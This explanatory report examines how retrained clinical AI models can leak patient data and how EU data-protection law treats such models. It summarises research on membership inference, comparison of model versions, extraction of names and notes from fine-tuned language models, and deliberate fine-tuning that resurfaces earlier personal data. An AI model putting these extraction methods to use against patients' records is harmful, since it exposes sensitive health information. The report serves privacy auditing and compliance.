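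They simulated 80 updates to each of three small language models, adding and removing up to 1% of the data each time. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of true periods it finds, was between 84 and 91 out of 100. With 40 updates to two Llama 3 models, of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the score was between 84 and 95. An F1 score does not measure how often a test would wrongly flag someone whose record the developer never used, so these figures cannot be read directly as a risk to the public.

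In one experiment, the attacker's F1 score fell from 90 with access to every version to 73 with half of them and 48 with a quarter. A vendor that releases one update a year therefore reveals less about when records were added than one that releases an update every month. Large updates may not offer the same protection. Fu and colleagues found that records became easier to date as updates grew from 0.1% to 10% of the data, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found that membership in a single update became harder to detect. The two studies measured different things, but their disagreement means a hospital should not assume that a large update protects the people in it.

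### Does it help to change fewer parameters?

Fine-tuning every parameter of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a layer's original table of parameters, W, unchanged and trains two narrow tables, A and B, whose product it adds:

new layer = W + A × B

If a layer has 4,096 by 4,096 parameters and the narrow tables are 8 numbers wide, the program trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

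This can reduce leakage sharply. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared both methods on the same models and the same set of news articles. The table shows the share of training records the test found at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
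| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The benefit shrank as the models grew. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) also found much less memorisation with LoRA, in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models that still performed well. But the number of trained parameters doesn't fully explain memorisation. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022), training only the last layer leaked more than training the whole model, possibly because that layer directly predicts the next word.

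An attacker can also compare versions of a model fine-tuned with LoRA, because the developer usually starts from a public model, which serves as the old version. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on 8,000 medical exam questions with three passes over the data. The best membership test reached an AUROC of 0.69 using the fine-tuned model alone and 0.78 when it also used the public model. After ten passes, the best tests reached an AUROC close to 1 on some models. The researchers had access to all the parameters, unlike a customer using the model through a web service.

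Dropout made no significant difference in *The Secret Sharer*, but in Ran and colleagues' tests it lowered the best AUROC by up to 0.15 while the model still worked well. They used dropout rates as high as 95%, and a vendor would have to check that its own model tolerates them.

Stopping training early is less promising. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots, which developers fine-tune on small sets of demonstrations. A membership test had an AUROC of 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The robots completed 60% of their tasks after 1,000 steps and around 70% later on, so stopping early enough to limit the leak would have meant they completed fewer tasks.

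Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that memorisation differed greatly between tasks. A vendor that tests for memorisation in a model that sorts notes into categories therefore cannot assume the result holds for a model that writes discharge letters.

### Older records can resurface

An update can also expose records from earlier training, and *The Janus Interface* (2023) showed that someone can cause this deliberately. It fine-tuned GPT-2 models on small sets of personal details, in one case only 30 examples, and recovered more than ten times as much personal data from their earlier training as it could before fine-tuning. A vendor that lets customers fine-tune its model should therefore consider whose data the model was already trained on.

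The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses from Enron, each address once. They saved a version after every tenth of the training and gave each version 25,000 prompts. Some addresses did not appear in the output of the version that had just trained on them but appeared in that of a later version. They call this assisted memorisation. In some of their settings, it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses.

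Later training text with similar names usually caused the addresses to appear. The researchers identified 177 such addresses, removed text that overlapped with the names in them from the later training data, and repeated that stage of training. All but 10 of the addresses then stopped appearing.

This weakens the case for relying on further training to make private text unrecoverable. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used general public text for the further training. A hospital's next batch of notes would mention many of the same doctors, wards and family names as the last one, so training on it could make old details recoverable again. An audit of an updated model should cover the records from earlier rounds as well as the new ones.

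### One patient's data can change another's exposure

Adding more people's data to a training set can increase the risk of exposure for those already in it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the same set of email addresses. The model trained on half of them revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Some of that increase is because there were more addresses to reveal. But addresses from the smaller sets also appeared up to about 7.5 times as often after the researchers added others.

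Removing some people's data from a training set can also make other people's data easier to detect. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) applied the likelihood-ratio test to models trained on 50,000 labelled photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test identified 1.5% of the training images, mostly from a small group of unusual ones. Excluding the 5,000 easiest to detect from the count gave a rate of 0.1% for the rest. The researchers then removed those 5,000 images from the training data and trained new models. The test now identified 0.6% of the remaining images, about six times as many as expected.

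The experiments ruled out several explanations for the increase in risk, including random noise and the smaller data set. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect. Freed-up room in the model to memorise other images was not the cause either, since replacing the removed images with unrelated odd ones did not restore the old level of protection. The most likely cause is that unusual images shield others that resemble them. Once the most unusual ones are gone, their neighbours become the outliers. For ten of the most affected images, removing 25 carefully chosen others produced more than half of the increase in risk.

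Borkar and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They removed every email address the model had revealed from the training data and repeated the fine-tuning, and the new model revealed different addresses. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds. Retraining on unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so chance variation between training runs does not explain the effect.

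These results come from photographs and email addresses, and clinical records may behave differently. If they behave similarly, a patient's objection could affect a relative. Suppose the woman with the rare blood disorder objects before the next update and the vendor leaves out her record. Her sister's record may then be the only one of its kind in the data, and easier to detect. This risk is no reason to refuse her objection, but the vendor should repeat its privacy tests after any change to the training set. Comparing model versions can also reveal what data the developer removed.

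### Who holds both versions of the sepsis model?

The risk to the hospital's patients depends on who can use both versions and what else those people know.

| Party | What it holds | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Both versions and its own records | Almost nothing new about its own patients, but possibly something about other hospitals' patients if the vendor pooled their data |
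| The vendor | Every version, and the coded records until it deletes them | After deletion, whether a person whose record it obtains again was in the data |
| The cloud company | Possibly backups of the records and all versions | The same as the vendor, if its staff can read the files |
| A second hospital that buys the updated product | The old and new releases | Whether a patient was also treated at the first hospital, and perhaps roughly when |
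| Staff who see only the outputs | Scores or alerts, from one version at a time | Something if they have exact scores from both versions for the same patient, very little from alerts alone |

If the hospital retrains the model for itself and keeps it on its own servers, comparing the old and new versions gives hardly anyone new information, because most people who could do so already have access to the records. The risk is greatest if the vendor ships the update to all its customers, who can then each compare the two versions.

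Even then, a second hospital would usually have its own record of a shared patient, with different laboratory values from a different stay. Tests of whether a record was in the training data work best with the exact record, so they would be less reliable here. A transferred patient is an exception, because the first hospital may have sent copies of its results with her.

The type of model determines what else could leak. A sepsis model that outputs one number could reveal that a patient's record was in the update, and perhaps what outcome it recorded. A language model fine-tuned on the nursing notes might also reveal phrases from them, such as a rare diagnosis next to a surname.

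Contract terms that restrict the update to this hospital also limit who can compare versions. The hospital's software can also make comparison harder by showing staff alerts or rounded scores instead of exact probabilities. Deleting the old version would prevent comparison, but the hospital may need that version if the update performs badly. The hospital could instead keep it on a server that ordinary users cannot query.

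None of this prevents a comparison of model versions if the vendor builds its notes tool on a public language model. Anyone can download the public model, so the hospital can protect its patients only by controlling access to the fine-tuned version and limiting what that version retains.

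## Memorisation measured in medical models

Most experiments on memorisation and model updates have used photographs, news articles or emails. Medical models are harder to test, because a good clinical model should predict facts about patients that it was not given. If a model links a patient's laboratory result to HIV, it may have stored that patient's record or learned what such results usually mean. The clearest way to distinguish the two is to compare the model's output for patients in the training data with its output for similar patients outside it. Some prominent studies did not make this comparison.

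### Structured hospital records

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports six tests of EHRMamba2, a model that reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, and predicts the codes that come next. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified American hospital records that researchers can access, so the team could check its output against the real histories.

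| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compared 100 generated codes with the patient's real history | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the best matches were mostly routine laboratory codes |
| Sensitive diagnosis | Removed codes directly related to a stigmatised condition and checked whether the model generated it anyway | No correct flags from demographics alone, up to 202 (out of about 280 flags) with 50 codes of history |
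| Probing | Trained a second model to read sensitive diagnoses from EHRMamba2's internal representation of a patient | Close to guessing |
| Membership | Compared the model's confidence on training records and on other records | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age and repeated the prompt | Predictions held for people of similar ages in the cases examined |
| Subgroup | Prompted with codes that occur only once in the data, and tested patients over 85 | Two worrying cases among the rare codes, none among the over-85s |

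For the sensitive-diagnosis test, the team generated many continuations of each history and flagged a patient if more than 30% of those continuations contained the condition. The table shows the number of correct flags and, in brackets, the share of all flags that were correct. Each group of conditions affected 5% to 7% of patients.

| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
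|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only (age) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 (35%) | 49 (47%) | 8 (89%) |
| First 20 codes | 8 (44%) | 41 (59%) | 11 (73%) |
| First 50 codes | 23 (41%) | 162 (58%) | 202 (72%) |

Even with 50 codes in the prompt, the model identified only 11% of the patients with a mental-health condition. An outsider would also need to know a good deal about a patient to write such a prompt.

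A correct flag does not show that the model remembered the patient. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. The researchers accepted this as sound inference because low counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who came to the emergency department and soon went home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. The researchers saw no relevant clue in the prompt and marked the case for further investigation, although heavy drinking often causes falls.

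The perturbation test follows up such cases by changing a detail that identifies the patient and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the prediction becomes much less likely, the model had probably tied the diagnosis to that person. The researchers checked the test on a toy model with a built-in memory that made it always produce a rare digit after the sequence 0, 1. When they changed the first digit, the rare digit appeared in only about 2.5% of outputs. EHRMamba2's predictions of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse stayed similar when the researchers changed the patient's age slightly, which suggests that the model was using a general pattern.

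Changing a patient's age is a less decisive test of memorisation in a real model. Alcohol abuse does vary with age, so a changed prediction can reflect a real clinical relationship. An unchanged prediction may still come from memory if the patient's other codes are distinctive enough to trigger it. The two worrying rare-code cases are also ambiguous, because the codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which are very close to the sensitive condition itself. Above all, the study doesn't report how often the model flags sensitive conditions in patients outside the training data.

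Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added a comparison between training patients and held-out patients in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a 49.5-million-parameter model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and ran three tests on both groups.

- **Reconstruction.** The model had to continue the histories of 3,000 patients from each group. With long prompts, it did better on training patients by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.
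- **Depression.** The researchers prompted the model with the shortest opening that matched only one training patient. At the best stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had the diagnosis and in 16.8% for held-out patients who had it. For patients without depression, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model could therefore pick out patients with depression slightly better than chance, but no better when it had trained on them.
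- **Random labels.** In a second model, each patient's record ended with a randomly chosen A or B. Medical knowledge cannot predict such a label, so any success on training patients must come from memory. The AUROC for recovering the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others.

The label test shows weak memorisation across the whole group, and the model gave few patients' labels confidently. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, it recovered their labels almost perfectly, which shows that the label test can detect strong memorisation. The vendor's 20,000 admissions fall between these two cases, and the study does not show how quickly the risk rises as the data set shrinks.

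Other 2026 studies disagree about how much clinical models reveal. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models preserve privacy, but cautions that an overtrained one can reveal whose data it was trained on. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) shows that an attacker can work out which public patient cohorts were used to train LORIS, a logistic-regression model for cancer patients. Logistic regression is among the simplest methods in medicine, so a hospital cannot assume that a small, transparent model is safe. A cohort may be a small study or a single institution, so identifying it can reveal something about its members.

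*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) studies models trained on heart recordings. Software cuts each recording into many similar windows, so the researchers combined the evidence from all of one person's windows. A hospital should likewise test by patient, since someone with eight admissions gives an attacker eight chances to detect that their data was used in training.

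### Clinical notes and language models

Early results on clinical text were reassuring. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, asked whether a hospital could safely publish a model trained on notes that still contained patients' names. They trained BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, on an earlier version of the MIMIC collection, and simple probes recovered no meaningful sensitive information. But BERT is small by today's standards, and hospitals now use models that write whole passages.

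Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut, so that they could suggest diagnoses. The researchers did not de-identify the records, because they wanted to see how much would leak. They prompted each model with the opening of a training record and counted outputs that copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of it. The results for the general-purpose version were:

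| Length of the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 protected details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers also read 200 outputs that clearly overlapped with the source records. They found 30 protected details that the automatic detection tool had missed and 98 other sensitive items, such as alcohol use, family circumstances and laboratory findings. A vendor that relies on automatic de-identification before training would probably leave some such details in the data.

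Stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaked limited copying but did not prevent it. In the medical version of the model, accuracy was best after the seventh pass over the data, when 7.5% of outputs contained a copied passage, compared with 11.6% after the tenth. Copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass. Carlini, Liu and colleagues saw the same early rise in a small network trained on ordinary text.

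These figures need some caution, partly because anyone who can prompt the model with 500 tokens of a record already holds part of it. The researchers compared each model with its version before fine-tuning, not with its output on unseen Yale patients, so some of the copied text may be Yale's standard wording, which a model could learn without storing any one record. An age or sex can also match by luck. However, the researchers did not try their hardest to extract data, so a determined attacker might obtain more.

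Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models memorise names. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich to write each patient's follow-up plan. People's names appeared in the input, but the models never had to produce them. The researchers then gave a model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training data and checked whether it could supply the name.

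A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supplied one correct name before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the researchers also gave it the first letter, it was right 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, but it produced only 15 different names in each case. The figure after fine-tuning varied widely between training runs and averaged about 46. A larger model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, gave 51 correct names before it had seen the summaries and 40 afterwards. Many of those 40 were probably common names or names that were easy to guess from the context, which a reader could have mistaken for leaks without the earlier figure.

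In this test, the 1-billion-parameter model produced no names from a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports. The study also complicates the finding that repetition drives memorisation, because a name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made the training steps ten times larger. The team suggests that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

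The Munich results probably understate the risk for some other projects. The researchers used a form of LoRA, which leaks less than full fine-tuning in most comparisons, and they call their extraction rate an approximate lower bound. They also could not group the documents by patient.

It is easier to detect whether a note was in a model's training data than to extract names from the model. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested three small models fine-tuned on clinical notes. At a 1% false-positive rate, its method identified 42.5% of the training notes for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 38.4% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.2% for GPT-2. Someone who tested 1,000 notes on the Llama model, half of them from the training data, would correctly flag about 213 and wrongly flag about 5. The vendor's notes model could therefore pass an extraction test and still reveal that a particular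 patient had stayed at the hospital.

Leaks can also happen without an attacker. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who accepts an autocomplete suggestion while writing a discharge note. The suggestion contains another patient's name, telephone number and cardiology appointment, copied from a training example. The mistake discloses that patient's data and could send the patient being discharged to the wrong appointment.

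### Medical images

#### When an image identifies the patient

Deleting the name from an X-ray file does not necessarily make the image anonymous. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two images show the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network reached an AUROC of 0.994 and was right for 95.6% of pairs. Someone who has one X-ray with a name on it could therefore search a "de-identified" collection for other images of that patient and their recorded diagnoses.

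The same technique can protect patients. In *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024) proposed using it to match CT scans to the right patient when the file's identifying details are lost or wrong. Their method was designed to work across scanners from different manufacturers, so changing equipment may not hide a patient's identity.

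A model that reproduces a scan could expose a patient in the same way. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) uses "fingerprint" for a feature unique to one person or image in the data, such as an unusual disease or implant. In its example, the attacker has never seen the training images but knows that one patient swallowed a ring. If a generated image shows the ring inside a copy of that patient's anatomy, the attacker has found the patient's scan. Even a partial copy may be enough if it includes the ring.

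#### Generators that copy scans

Hospitals would like to share synthetic images instead of real ones, but that protects patients only if the synthetic images don't copy real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, on four data sets. They generated as many images as there were training images and used a second network to find copies of the training images, including rotated or flipped ones. The ranges in the table cover two model designs.

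| Data set | Training images | Training images copied | Synthetic images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 242 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The copy detector makes mistakes, but too few to explain these results. It wrongly reported copies for 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays from patients whose images were not in the training data. Two radiologists graded 50 of the detected X-ray copies, and each rejected only 6. They judged most of the others to be copies with small structural differences, such as missing vessels or foreign objects. Those differences could remove the feature that would identify a patient, so the rate of copying overstates the rate of identification.

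More data reduced the share of images copied but not the number of patients affected. When the X-ray training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 images with the same number of training passes, the share copied fell from over half to 17.7%, but the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the training images cut copying from 32.6% to 5.6% for X-rays, but by only a few percentage points for heart CT scans.

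The risk of copying depends partly on the type of generator. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. On brain MRI and chest X-rays, the diffusion models were much more likely to copy their training images. The researchers had begun to suspect copying when tools trained on diffusion images performed as well as tools trained on real scans. Dar and colleagues found no true copies from a GAN trained on X-rays, but another non-diffusion generator copied 40% to 58% of its three-dimensional training scans. Radiologists generally preferred the diffusion images, so choosing a safer generator may mean accepting worse images.

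Results can also differ between types of scan of the same organ. *RELICT-NI*, a study of generated brain scans, classified as replicas 90% of ordinary CT scans but 10% of MR angiograms, which show blood vessels. *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis* notes that memorisation seems to occur especially in fine-tuned generators and in those that users steer with extra inputs.

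Copy detectors are still being developed. *LCMem* (2025) criticises existing ones as inconsistent and overconfident, and argues that a detector must recognise both a degraded copy of an image and a different image of the same person. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) proposes a measure that still recognises a patient's anatomy after changes in brightness or added noise. A hospital that checks only for pixel-by-pixel matches could therefore release recognisable copies.

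#### Classifiers that never produce an image

A model that only outputs disease labels cannot reproduce a scan, but it can reveal whose scans it was trained on. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The study kept existing image models fixed and trained only a small final part, the head, to detect findings. For each set-up, it trained 200 heads on random halves of the audited patients and applied the likelihood-ratio test.

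| Fixed image model and trained head | Diagnostic AUROC | Membership AUROC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, single layer | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% |
| RAD-DINO, single layer | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, larger head | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% |

The larger head on RAD-DINO leaked far more than the single layer and diagnosed no better, so a vendor could avoid much of this risk by choosing the single layer. The RAD-DINO figures are less certain because its developers had included CheXpert in its original training data, but the larger head also leaked more on a second collection and with the other image models. Removing information about sex, race and age from the image representations did not reduce the leak. Unusual patients were more exposed, whatever their demographic group.

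### Where the risk is high, and what a failed attack proves

The highest memorisation rates come from generators trained on a few hundred or thousand scans and from language models prompted with long stretches of a record. Models of structured records trained on more than 200,000 patients showed little memorisation. These groups differ in several ways, so training set size alone does not explain the gap. In the X-ray classifiers, memorisation depended on choices such as the classification head and the length of training, even when the patients were the same.

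Evidence on rare patients is mixed. Knolle and colleagues, cited by Askari and Golnari, found that membership risk in medical imaging is concentrated in a small group of patients. In the EHRMamba2 tests, the model made no correct sensitive flags for patients over 85. But it also generated rare codes less often than they occurred in the data, so a test that relies on the model generating a rare diagnosis could miss information it has memorised.

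Risk also depends on what an outsider already knows and what the model would add. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues propose judging each leak on both points. An outsider can get a copied scan from a general prompt without knowing anything about the patient, but to write a 500-token prompt they must already have most of a page of the patient's notes. The researchers also distinguish a model that stays inside a hospital from one that its developer publishes, because far more people can probe a published model.

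Sceptics argue that researchers exaggerate these threats. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) contends that membership attacks work well on overfitted models but poorly on well-trained ones, and that an inference threatens privacy only if it is unequivocal, which is rare. This objection is fair for tests that only beat chance, but weaker for the clinical-notes models, where one method identified about 40% of members of the training data in two of the three models with few false alarms. It is also weaker for image generators that reproduce the training scan itself.

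A successful attack also needs checking, because a model can write a convincing patient history, or even a passage identical to a real one, without having trained on it. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues advise researchers to compare outputs with the training data. The Munich team did this, and also counted the names guessed by models that had not been trained on that data.

A failed attack shows that one method, with one kind of access, did not work on the patients tested. Lehman and colleagues' simple probes provide little evidence about stronger methods or larger models. The audit by Stibbe and colleagues is more informative because its label test detected memorisation in the overtrained model. Their depression test had no such control, and given its margin of error, disclosure could have been up to 1.6 percentage points higher for training patients than for others.

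A small test that finds no leaks does not rule out harm. If the vendor tests 300 randomly chosen patients and finds no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 200 records among the hospital's 20,000 admissions. Testing more patients would reduce this uncertainty. The vendor should also test patients with rare conditions separately, because a random sample of 300 may contain none of them.

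## Whether a retrained model is itself personal data, and how a person can be removed from it

Even if a test finds no leaks among 300 patients, up to about 200 of the hospital's 20,000 admission records could still leak. This matters legally because the EDPB applies its anonymity test to every person in the training data, not to the average patient. If the model fails that test for some of them, its parameter file is personal data, and patients' rights of access, objection and erasure apply to it.

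### The anonymity test in Opinion 28/2024

A model designed to supply personal data about the people it was trained on can never count as anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. An assistant that a hospital trains to answer questions about named former patients would not be anonymous either.

For any other model, an authority has to consider two likelihoods:

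- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, for instance by analysing its parameters
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

Both must be insignificant for every person in the training data, given all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Those means depend on the training data and method, how the developer released the model, what other information an attacker could obtain, the time and cost involved, and the available technology. The Board includes in "anyone else" people who were never supposed to have the model, such as a thief.

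The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", though the risk need not be zero. It also mentions membership inference as a realistic way to learn something from a model, so a model might fail the test for anonymity without reproducing a sentence of its training data.

### What evidence a regulator may ask for

The controller has to prove that the model is anonymous. The table lists the main points the Board suggests authorities examine, with questions they might put to the hospital's vendor.

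| What the authority examines | Possible question about the sepsis or notes model |
|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Did the vendor need the free-text notes? |
| Preparation of the data | How many names did the filter miss? |
| Training method | Did the vendor limit overfitting or use differential privacy? |
| Outputs | Do users see exact scores or only alerts? |
| Engineering checks | Did anyone confirm that the vendor trained the model as planned? |
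| Attack tests | Who ran which attacks, how often, and on which patients? |
| Documentation | Do the files include the impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice and the risks that remain? |

The Board also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. An 8-billion-parameter language model that the vendor fine-tunes on the hospital's notes has 400,000 parameters per admission, while a 30-parameter scoring formula has about 670 admissions per parameter. The formula has far less room to store details of individual patients, although even simple clinical models can leak patient information.

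The Board likewise treats a passed test as evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the vendor took effective measures, it can find that the vendor has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the Board's list into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for warning signs, which include names or exact dates in the data, rare cases, duplicates, many parameters relative to the data, and fine-tuning on personal data. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, and a model with none of them may still have memorised some of its training data. A model that the vendor fine-tunes on the nursing notes would show most of these signs.

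One of the CNIL's examples closely resembles the hospital's case. A hospital pre-trains a language model on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there, treat the reports as equally easy to extract and protect the model as if it were a file of patient reports, or it can run harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. Stopping saves money on testing, but the safeguards may cost more later.

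These tests take skill, and the sector has no common tool for them. In its 18-month *PANAME* project, CNIL is working with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners on a shared software library for testing models' privacy.

### Internal and published models

According to the EDPB, an authority may reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can download. Because an unknown number of people can probe a downloadable model with unknown methods, the authority can expect that model to withstand harder tests.

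However, internal use does not make a model anonymous. The CNIL notes that limited access can lower the likelihood of identification without making it insignificant. Hospital staff are few, but they are well informed about patients. A doctor who sees the notes model produce a phrase about a priest and a church roof may recognise the priest at once, while a stranger would learn very little from it.

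The CNIL also distinguishes the model from the system that contains it. A vendor could keep a non-anonymous model on its own server and give customers only rounded scores through a secure interface. If attack tests show that users cannot access the model or extract personal data from the scores, the customers' use of the system may fall outside the GDPR. The CNIL recommends that the vendor share enough documentation for customers to check this. The vendor's parameter file would still be personal data. This arrangement would suit a second hospital that wants the sepsis alerts without responsibility for the first hospital's patient data.

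### The Hamburg view that language models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the Board's Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model never contains personal data. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Software splits the training text into tokens. The invented name "Mia Müller" becomes four fragments: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
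2. Training stores only numerical relationships between such fragments, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü". These describe the language, not a person.
3. The CJEU has treated data such as IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle numbers as personal because they point to a particular person. Fragments and their relationships do not.
4. Privacy attacks do not change this, because they take disproportionate effort and may be illegal, so they are not means reasonably likely to be used.

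If this is right, storing a language model is not processing, and nobody can demand access to it or erasure from it. People would have rights only over the system's inputs and outputs. An organisation that uses another company's model would not be affected if that model was trained unlawfully, though anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model on personal data still needs a legal basis. The Hamburg authority cited its Danish counterpart, which in 2023 had compared a model to a statistical report.

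The second step is the weakest, because a text file can identify someone even though its individual letters do not. The question is whether someone can recover the information, and the Llama model fine-tuned at Yale reproduced 901 names from patient records. The Hamburg paper itself accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, and the vendor proposes to build a fine-tuned model.

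The fourth step depends on how much money and work is needed. The paper cites research in which 25 million queries cost $200, but adds that this leaves out the expertise needed and the work of comparing outputs with nine terabytes of training text. A member of the vendor's staff would need to compare them with only 20,000 admissions. The Hamburg authority's point that a plausible output does not prove memorisation is stronger. The Munich team found the same when its larger model guessed more names before it was trained on any discharge summaries than afterwards.

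The authority may have abandoned this argument. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that it did so on 22 May 2025, at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Her account relies on two people who were present, and the official minutes do not record what the authority said. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. A German hospital would therefore be unwise to rely on the 2024 paper.

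### The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another

Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the CJEU decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

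The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, as Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) summarise in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*. But it also held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation collecting them, at the time of collection. The comments were personal data for the SRB, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote them.

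The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling. The Board adopted the draft in July 2026 and opened it to public comment until 30 October. Three of its points are relevant to the hospital's plans.

A company that processes data on another organisation's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from that organisation's perspective. When the vendor fine-tunes a copy of the model on the hospital's instructions, the coded records are personal data for the vendor because they are personal data for the hospital.

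When a company decides for itself why and how to use data, whether the data are personal is judged from that company's position. The Board's example is a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Coded laboratory values might likewise be anonymous for a vendor that trains its own product. The hospital would still have to tell patients about the vendor, as the SRB should have done about Deloitte.

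The vendor can lose that advantage by passing the data on. If a transfer is reasonably likely, and the vendor cannot rule out that the recipient could identify someone, the data are personal for the transfer and for the recipient, and indirectly for the vendor too. The same reasoning should apply to a model's parameter file. If the vendor ships the model to forty hospitals, and one of them has treated the same patients and can recognise them, the vendor cannot rely on not having the key itself.

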